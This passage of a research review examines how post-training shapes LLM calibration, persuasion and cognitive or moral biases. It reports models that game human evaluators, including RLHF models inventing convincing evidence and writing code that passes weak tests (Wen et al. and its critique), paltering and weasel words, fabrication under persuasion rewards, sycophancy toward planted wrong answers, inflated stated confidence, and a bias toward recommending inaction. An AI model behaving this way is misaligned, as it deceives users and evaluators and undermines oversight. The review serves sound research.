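Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 70% has a calibration error of zero, but its users can't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks correct answers above wrong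 ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

### Calibration before and after training

The best-known evidence is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites the report among work showing that pretrained models are well calibrated and that later training harms their calibration. The plots compare the base model with the post-trained model, so they can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of preference training. Earlier researchers had tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, so the 2026 paper also raises the possibility that the format itself causes part of the problem.

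*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the effects of instruction tuning and preference training in one model family. The base version of Mistral 7B and a version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

The training objectives may explain this. Next-token prediction penalises a model for probabilities that don't match the frequencies in its data. If the answer to a type of question is B 70% of the time, the model does best by giving B a probability of 70%. Reward optimisation doesn't train the model to match these frequencies. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer one unit higher than the alternatives, whether or not it is correct. With β multiplying the reward, as in the earlier formulas,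 optimisation at β = 2 multiplies the answer's odds by e², or about 7.4. Its probability rises to 92%, but the model is still right only 60% of the time.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a similar argument in *Know When You're Wrong* and test it on Qwen3 4B. They trained three copies of the model on the same data from seven benchmarks, which covered reading, common sense, news topics, trivia and school mathematics. For the classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

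| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training clearly did best. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO also made the model's confidence less reliable, but the table mostly doesn't show that. Both methods reduced calibration error, and only DPO worsened the AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised training can repair calibration than that reward optimisation damages it. The supervised model was also trained on the benchmarks used to test it, so the repair may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

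Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration errors to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and an unchanged confidence. Higher accuracy can't explain all of the reduction, because on trivia questions without supporting documents, GRPO left accuracy almost unchanged (54.2% before, 54.4% after) while the calibration error fell from 0.255 to 0.191. Training included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, which may have helped.

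The difference matters when a system acts on the model's confidence. In another test, the model looked up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change raised the rate from 2% to 84%.

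*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result. GRPO gave accuracy about 3% higher than supervised training, but left most confidence values near 1, where they had started. In these two experiments, the overconfidence was mostly there already, and reward optimisation failed to fix it.

Finished assistants also differ widely in the confidence they state. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their authors' ages and sexes. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time and 64% confident, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 94% accuracy and 67% confidence. The test used only three texts, chosen because they defy stereotypes, so it is weak evidence of how the models behave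 elsewhere, but it does show that modern assistants are not always overconfident.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Raters tend to like assured, polished answers, so a reward model could learn to favour confidence itself. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this using responses from RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one is marked as better. They made two copies of a response, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, and checked which copy got the higher reward.

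The two models described in most detail, a reward model named ArmoRM and a Tülu 2 model trained with DPO, consistently favoured the high-confidence copy of a response. This is reasonable for a good response, where high confidence is justified, but the models did the same with the worse response of each pair. They also chose the worse response much more often than before when the researchers gave it a high confidence score and the better one a low score.

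Assistants express more confidence after preference training, as one would expect from such rewards. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The instruction-tuned versions used a range of ratings, but after preference training with PPO or DPO, the models mostly used the top of the scale.

The paper's measurements of PPO's effect on calibration are mixed, although its text says that PPO made calibration worse. For Llama 3 8B, PPO lowered the calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B answering without step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised the error in 5 of 6 comparisons, each time by less than 0.02.

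One of the Llama results shows how both findings can be true. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and lowered the calibration error from 0.437 to 0.257. When a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. That gives about 98% before PPO and nearly 100% after. The model became slightly more confident and much more accurate, so the error fell.

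### Why the reward determines the confidence

The effect of such a preference can be worked out exactly. Let p be the true chance that an answer is right, and c the confidence the model states. Let z be 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. Under a squared-error score, also called the Brier score, the model receives −(c − z)². On average that is

−p × (1 − c)² − (1 − p) × c²

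The slope of this expression with respect to c is 2 × (p − c). Raising the stated confidence therefore helps when c is below p and hurts when c is above p, so the best choice is c = p. A score under which honest reporting is the best strategy is called a proper scoring rule.

Now add a bonus of k for each unit of stated confidence, as a reward model that likes confident answers would. The slope becomes 2 × (p − c) + k, which is zero at

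c = p + k/2

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right (p = 0.6) and the confidence bonus is k = 0.2, the model earns the most on average by stating 0.7. Stating 0.6 earns −0.24 + 0.12 = −0.12 on average, while stating 0.7 earns −0.25 + 0.14 = −0.11. The bonus raises every stated confidence by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%, so the model states 100% both for an answer with a 90% chance of being right and for one with a 99% chance.

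Ordinary RLHF usually has no squared-error term to offset the bonus. If the reward contains only the bonus, it is highest when the model states 100% confidence in every answer, however small k is. The drift penalty and the length of training then determine how close the model gets to 100%.

A reward for correctness alone has a slope of zero, so it doesn't constrain stated confidence. Confidence can still rise during training, by the covariance rule described earlier. If a model's more confident responses to a question are right more often, rewarding correct responses also makes high confidence more common, and nothing in the reward stops stated confidence from exceeding the model's accuracy.

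*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, April 2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO for 750 steps, rewarding both agreement and certainty. A response earned +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, the calibration error was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for a copy trained on ordinary trivia answers and 0.103 for the copy trained to be sycophantic.

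The experiment did not show the collapse named in the paper's title, since a difference of 0.006 is well within chance (p = 0.38). But the result doesn't rule out that sycophantic training makes models overconfident. The training gave a bonus for confident wording, while Sahoo measured the probabilities of the options A to D, so the test could have missed a change in how much certainty the model's answers expressed. The training may also have been too weak. Before it began, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited the effect.

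### Rewarding honest confidence

The obvious remedy is to put the squared-error score into the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the version that Damani and colleagues introduced:

reward = z − (c − z)²

The correctness term z is essential because, with the squared-error score alone, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that states its true chance p of being correct gets an average reward of p², which always rises when the model is right more often.

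The relative weight of the terms also matters. If the squared error counts double, a model that answers and reports its true chance p of being right scores 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. On a question it would get right 30% of the time, the model would average −0.12 this way, so it does better by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which scores 0.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves which rewards avoid this problem and describes small models trained with several of them. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions about several source texts. The researchers removed two of the texts at random.

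| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, doubling the squared error did proportionally more harm on harder questions. The same reward cut accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but did almost no harm on BigMath, another mathematics set, so a developer who tested only on BigMath would have missed the fault.

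The correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident models, and the balanced reward produced well-calibrated ones on BigMath. The pattern was similar for two other small models, except in one run where many answers had an invalid format. The balanced reward lowered accuracy on DeepMath-103K by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the models' errors generally shifted in the intended direction. This could be useful where one kind of error is worse than the other, as with an assistant that answers medical questions.

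Even with a good reward, reinforcement learning learns only from the confidence values that the model samples, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* points out. If a model always states between 90% and 100%, training can move it towards 90% but has no example of 40% to reinforce. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that the updates for accuracy and calibration can also conflict when one reward combines them. It proposes training the two separately, using the share of correct answers in a group of responses to the same question as a guide for confidence. If 10 of 16 responses are correct, for example, the target would be about 63%.

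These methods need to know which answers are correct, which RLHF on open-ended requests usually can't provide. Leng and colleagues designed two remedies that don't need this. The first trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on responses that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the response, and computes

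adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of rewards) × (c − 0.5)

where r is the score without the confidence statement. High confidence then pays only if the response scores above average. On CommonsenseQA, with Llama 3 answering directly, ordinary PPO had a calibration error of 0.173. The first remedy reduced it to 0.121 and the second to 0.046, with slightly higher accuracy in both cases.

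The remedies brought average confidence closer to average accuracy, but the AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.59 in all three versions, so the model's confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The second remedy isn't a proper scoring rule, because its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence c, which makes the best confidence to state always 0% or 100%. Both remedies also use the reward, or the raters' choice, as a substitute for the truth, so a persuasive falsehood that scores well would earn more reward if the model stated it with certainty.

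### Can RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

An answer can mislead people without stating any confidence if the argument for it is persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models mislead people in this way in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study checked programs with a few simple tests.

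They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether the outputs were correct. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. RLHF hardly improved correctness, but people approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other story reward. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

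The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass the tests people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the story experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could rarely find the right answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it couldn't recognise a right answer. The model being trained could therefore learn almost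 nothing except how to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which about a third of the prompts had also been cut short.

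In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. They say that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the story to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long document. The human results still stand, because people did accept more wrong answers. Given the objection, though, they show that RLHF can teach a model to persuade when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts, and they provide little evidence about training in which both do.

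*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Weasel words make a claim vaguer, so a model can become more misleading without sounding more certain, and better calibration alone wouldn't prevent this.

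Rewarding persuasion directly has a stronger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that using reinforcement learning to reward a model for how far it shifted people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones. The model's honesty and persuasiveness both improved when training combined instructions on which strategies to use, a stronger starting model and an alignment term in the reward.

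## Do biases in reasoning and moral choice come from pretraining or from fine-tuning?

Assistants often show human-like biases in reasoning and choice that their base models seem to lack, which suggests that the biases come from fine-tuning. ("Fine-tuning" can mean instruction tuning, preference training or both, and many studies compare only a base model with a finished assistant.) But when researchers gave the same instruction data to different base models, the resulting biases depended more on the base model than on the data. These findings can both be true if pretraining leaves a model with tendencies that tuning then brings out or redirects, though this explanation fits some biases better than others.

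### Biases that appear after tuning

The best-known argument that these biases come from fine-tuning is based on 2023 experiments by Itzhak and colleagues, who used the control and treatment prompts described earlier. They tested for the decoy effect (an inferior third option changes the choice between the first two), the certainty effect (people switch to a gain once it becomes certain) and belief bias (a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid).

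Belief bias has two scores, one for valid arguments with believable conclusions and one for invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Each score is the model's accuracy on those arguments minus its accuracy on similar arguments about invented things.

| Bias score | GPT-3 base | DaVinci-002 | DaVinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
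| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper target | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy effect, more expensive target | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

DaVinci-002 is a version of GPT-3 with instruction tuning, and DaVinci-003 also had reinforcement learning. The certainty score rose at both steps, although OpenAI did not publish exactly how the models differed. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct had only instruction tuning, so a model can acquire these biases without preference learning.

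The decoy results are less regular, and two of them show how a bias score can mislead. The GPT-3 base model nearly always chose whichever option came last. Such a model picks the target in half of the two-option control prompts and a third of the three-option treatment prompts, so it scores 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17 whatever the products are. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so its score for that target could not rise much above zero.

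A bias score near zero can mean that a model chooses consistently, or that it hardly responds to the content of the question. Only a model that follows an argument well enough to judge it can be misled by a believable conclusion. Among the three GPT-3 models, accuracy on the logic problems and belief bias rose together. GPT-4 was an exception, with 84% accuracy and lower belief scores than either DaVinci-002 or DaVinci-003.

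### Did the base models get a fair test?

Itzhak and colleagues scored base and tuned models differently. For base models, they compared the probabilities of the listed answers, correcting for the probability the model gave each answer after only the word "Answer:". For tuned models, they mostly read the answer from the generated text. A small test of the same correction on tuned models gave similar results, so the scoring method is less likely to explain the whole difference between the two kinds of model.

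Itzhak and colleagues also introduced the models to the format by first showing them answered questions on unrelated subjects, such as whether one would prefer a white or a black shirt. With these examples, the certainty score of the base Mistral model rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without them. So tuning was not needed to create this bias, at least in this model. The scores of the other base models stayed low, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the general pattern. They left open whether the biases came from pretraining, fine-tuning or a mixture.

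### Moral advice that favours doing nothing

A second line of evidence for fine-tuning as the source of bias concerns moral choices. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, *PNAS*, 2025) compared language models with people on this bias. In the study, 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1.

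The models were more altruistic than people in the problems about the common good. In the moral dilemmas, they usually recommended inaction and had a stronger omission bias than people. A second experiment, with 474 participants, confirmed this and also found a bias towards answering "no". A third, with 491 participants, found both biases in the models' answers to everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

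The two biases are easy to confuse because "no" often means doing nothing. Suppose someone is unsure whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate. They could ask "Should I leave and help?" or "Should I stay rather than help?". If a hypothetical model recommends helping 30% of the time when asked the first question and 50% when asked the second, it has a yes–no bias of 20 percentage points, because helping requires a "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second. Testing for omission bias requires changing which choice counts as doing nothing. For example, one version of a question could describe someone who would keep helping people by staying in their current job, and another could describe someone who would have to take that job to help.

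According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. The average yes–no gap was 4.6 points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

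To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Because Centaur had also been fine-tuned, its result suggests that the biases come from training as a chatbot rather than from fine-tuning in general.

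The comparison covers one model family and can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. The paper presents only "some evidence that suggests" fine-tuning induces the biases. *OMIT the Action* (2026) also criticises the earlier measurement of omission bias for relying on only 13 pairs of scenarios, few model families and a single ethical conflict, between weighing consequences and following moral rules.

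Evidence from individual training stages strengthens the case for preference training, though for a different bias. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a tendency to favour harmless options through the released checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. With plain-text prompts, the tendency stayed flat from the base model through instruction tuning, jumped at the DPO stage and did not change in the final stage. OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same stages but stayed close to its base model throughout. The Instruct model's preference pairs ranked chat responses, while the Think model's pairs contrasted a strong reasoner's answers with a weak one's. The likely cause is preference data about how an assistant should behave, since DPO on the Think model's data didn't produce the bias, although the two models' training differed in other ways too.

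### Swapping the instruction data

Comparing a model before and after tuning shows when a bias becomes visible, but not whether another base model would have acquired the same bias from the same data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with a method they call cross-tuning. They trained each of two base models on its usual instruction dataset and, separately, on the other model's. Biases should be similar among models trained on the same data if the data determine them, or among models with the same base if pretraining does.

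They chose OLMo 7B and T5 11B because tuning had changed the two models' biases in different ways. In T5, all three scores they compared rose. In OLMo, the certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13 and the score for valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32, while the score for invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53. So tuning doesn't always make a model more biased in the human direction. OLMo's scores for valid and invalid arguments may also have a simpler explanation than belief bias. Tuning may have made the model answer "invalid" more often whenever an argument was about real things, which would lower its accuracy on valid arguments and raise it on invalid ones.

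The researchers trained each of the four combinations of model and data three times, each time with a different random seed, which changes such things as the order of the training examples. They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases. Thirty of the tests came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 30,000 test cases. In one test, a quality manager has to decide what share of the testing equipment to give to a new procedure. The treatment version begins with the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If this irrelevant number raises the answer from 40% to 50%, the anchoring score is (50 − 40) / 50 = 0.20.

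The table shows the average scores for three of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tülu 2 data | OLMo, Flan data | T5, Tülu 2 data | T5, Flan data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The belief scores are the clearest evidence for pretraining. Changing the instruction data moved them by 0.02 or 0.03, while changing the base model moved them by about 0.3. The framing effect, in which a different description of the same facts changes the choice, also varied with the base model. Loss aversion varied with the instruction data instead, and all six models trained on Tülu 2 scored higher than all six trained on Flan. One such exception among 32 biases could be chance, and the original OLMo assistant scored only −0.02 for loss aversion even though its developers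 had also used Tülu 2.

To compare all the biases together, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between models. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base model and 1.33 between models with different ones, a difference of 12%. Grouping the models by instruction data gave a difference of only 4%, and grouping them at random gave 1%.

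By this measure, the base model mattered about three times as much as the instruction data. But models with the same base were still nearly as far from each other as from the other models. Some of that distance was due to chance in training. The three T5 models trained on Flan differed only in their random seed, but they scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias. Pretraining was the stronger of the two influences tested, but this doesn't show that it accounts for most of a model's biases.

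### How secure is the case for pretraining?

OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data, so the experiment can't show which of these differences caused the base model's effect. It also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. LoRA may leave more of the base model's behaviour in place, which would make the influence of pretraining look larger than it is. The retrained models only partly reproduced the originals. For T5 fine-tuned on Flan, the score for valid arguments averaged 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the original Flan-T5.

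A second comparison addresses some of these objections. Itzhak and colleagues analysed six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, which are about the same size. These models also grouped by base model, and the instruction data made little difference. However, there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect grouping would arise by chance one time in ten.

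The most important limit is that the base models' scores for valid arguments were close to zero before tuning (0.04 and −0.03). After tuning, OLMo's scores were negative and T5's were positive, whichever dataset the researchers used. So pretraining affected how the models would respond to tuning, but had not given them a visible bias that tuning then preserved.

### When the wording decides the result

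All these comparisons assume that a model changes its answer because of the biasing cue. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by also making changes that people ignore. They started from American opinion-survey questions and wrote versions known to shift people's answers. One replaced a neutral question about national unity with a leading one that began "Wouldn't you agree" and suggested that the country had grown more united since the pandemic began. Other versions contained only typing errors or scrambled letters. Nine models answered each question 50 times.

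No model reproduced all five human biases that the researchers tested, and every model reacted to at least some of the meaningless edits. The Llama 2 chat models, which were trained with RLHF, generally reacted less than their base models to the cues that influence people, especially changes of wording, but tended to react more to the meaningless edits. Across the 29 comparisons in which both versions shifted significantly, the RLHF model's shift was 81% larger on average, and it was larger in 23 of them. The researchers found no clear effect of instruction tuning by itself.

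This conflicts with the idea that alignment training generally makes models' biases more human. It also shows that the usual test lacks a control. Random changes of answer would cancel out in a bias score, but a typing error can push a model's answers consistently in one direction, and the extra text that carries a cue might do the same. To attribute a shift to the cue, researchers need to compare the prompt containing it with one containing an irrelevant edit, as well as with the unedited prompt.

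Moral tests can be even more fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of Llama 2 7B Chat's apparent moral preferences. With the new labels, the model nearly always either chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

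The original experiment always put action under one label and inaction under the other, so a model that simply preferred one label would seem to have a strong opinion about intervening. Other attributes were also unevenly distributed. In about three quarters of the scenarios that varied the number of lives, the first case had "more" rather than "fewer" as its preferred value.

Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.61% of scenarios, Llama 3 8B in 1.28%, and Llama 2 7B Chat in none. Llama 3.1 70B did favour saving more lives, and humans over pets, fairly consistently as long as the labels stayed the same. Models did well when the choice was simply between killing people and sparing them, so they could follow the instructions, but they became inconsistent when values conflicted.

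These results weaken claims that a model has a particular moral view, but they don't undermine Cheung and colleagues' finding of a yes–no bias, since that bias is itself an effect of wording. They matter more for omission bias. The second experiment in the *PNAS* paper reworded the dilemmas to check for this kind of problem, and the bias remained, but it is still uncertain whether it would remain across many more wordings and scenarios. The comparison between the base and chat versions of Llama is also uncertain, because a base model that chose mostly by label or position would show no omission bias even if it had no consistent moral judgement.

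### More capable, more human or less biased?

Capability also complicates the comparison because it affects different biases differently. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models questions on which people usually depart from standard economic theory. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a further $500 and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In another, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the final amount is either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people choose the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second.

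On questions like this, which concern preferences, more advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 matched the usual human answer on one of six questions, Claude 3 Haiku on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. On questions about beliefs, such as predicting what comes next from past data, more advanced or larger models gave less human-like answers and were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

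Bini and colleagues suggest that RLHF may explain the first trend, because it trains models towards human preferences, and that more training data and greater capacity may explain the second. They offer both explanations as conjectures and did not compare models before and after RLHF. Newer and larger models differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the trends could come from either.

Other findings also suggest that there is no single trend. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. It also cites a study of eight biases in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, resisted framing better than other models but did no better on the remaining biases. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on the self-driving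 car dilemmas. The larger open models and the proprietary ones were relatively close to human judgements, but updating a model did not always bring it closer.

Even a reliable reduction in bias might not be an improvement. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that biases are often useful shortcuts, and that correcting one requires a choice about what the right answer should be. A doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate rather than its death rate may be telling the patient something about how it compares with the alternatives. A patient who responds to that wording is illogical only if the numbers are all that matters. A self-driving car without omission bias would still need a rule about when to swerve, and no such rule can be morally neutral.

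This objection is strong for framing, because wording can carry real information, and for belief bias, because believable conclusions are often correct. It is much weaker for a bias towards "no". Two users in the same situation may ask opposite questions, one whether to leave and the other whether to stay, and answering "no" to both gives them opposite advice, which doesn't help either of them.

### Does tuning reveal a bias or create it?

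If pretraining creates biases that tuning reveals, those biases should be detectable in the base model. The most direct attempt to find them there concerns sycophancy and related errors on multiple-choice questions. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied cases in which a model abandons a correct answer because of a cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong option or a false record of the model's own earlier answer. They looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are small components of the network that move information between parts of the text.

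In three tuned models, resetting eight attention heads to their state without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's weights for the important heads into a tuned model barely changed its behaviour, which suggests that tuning had not built the tendency into those heads.

The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a biasing cue. In chat format, the model began to follow such cues at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Because the 200 examples were so few and contained no cues, they probably taught the model to apply in chat a tendency it already had elsewhere, rather than creating that tendency.

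The test format had hidden this because most of the base models rarely answered correctly in chat format and so had few correct answers to change. When both the base and tuned versions read plain text instead, tuning reduced the tendency in four of six models and clearly increased it in only one. This may help explain the opposite finding in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), where four of five base models changed their answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as the tuned versions. Even in that study, the base models contained a weak internal trace of the bias, which tuning strengthened three- to fivefold and reorganised.

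Tuning can strengthen a tendency as well as reveal it. Gupta and colleagues found that the final reinforcement learning stage, which used verifiable rewards, increased the influence of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. But the heads they identified played only a modest part in sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions, so their result may not extend to ordinary conversation, let alone to the decoy effect or omission bias.

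Preferences among arbitrary options are a simpler kind of bias, and they show how pretraining and tuning could each contribute. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They then asked the same question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a strong preference "deep" if the model kept giving the same answer across settings, and "shallow" if the preference depended on the original wording.

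In OLMo 3 7B, deep biases, which survive many rewordings, affected 9.8% of questions in the base model and 12.6% at the end of training. Shallow biases, which appear only with a particular wording, rose from 8.0% to 25.0% after instruction tuning and to 38.9% by the end. The deepest biases of the instruction-tuned model matched the base model's favourite answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the shallowest. If cognitive biases behave similarly, deep ones are more likely to come from pretraining and shallow ones from tuning. However, these results concern preferences, such as a favourite butterfly, rather than reasoning errors, and nobody has yet traced the certainty effect or omission bias through every training stage.

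The idea that pretraining plants biases and tuning reveals them therefore fits the answers that models give up under a cue, and probably the certainty effect in Mistral. For belief bias in OLMo and T5, "redirects" is more accurate than "reveals", because the base models showed almost no bias and then moved in opposite directions after tuning. The idea fits least well with the preference for harmless options, which appeared at one stage in the model whose preference data ranked chat responses, and not in its sibling. Omission bias in Llama 3.1 may be similar, but a comparison of three versions isn't enough to establish that. Pretraining can also affect biases through the preference stage. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models inherit some of their values from the base models they are built on.

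The explanation also can't be refuted if every bias that appears after tuning counts as one that was hidden before. A stricter version would examine the base model in a format in which it can already do the task, and predict before any tuning which biases it will develop. The most direct test would be to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text and give them all the same fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues considered this experiment for their 2025 paper but rejected it as too expensive.

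## Does alignment training favour particular values and narrow the range of answers?

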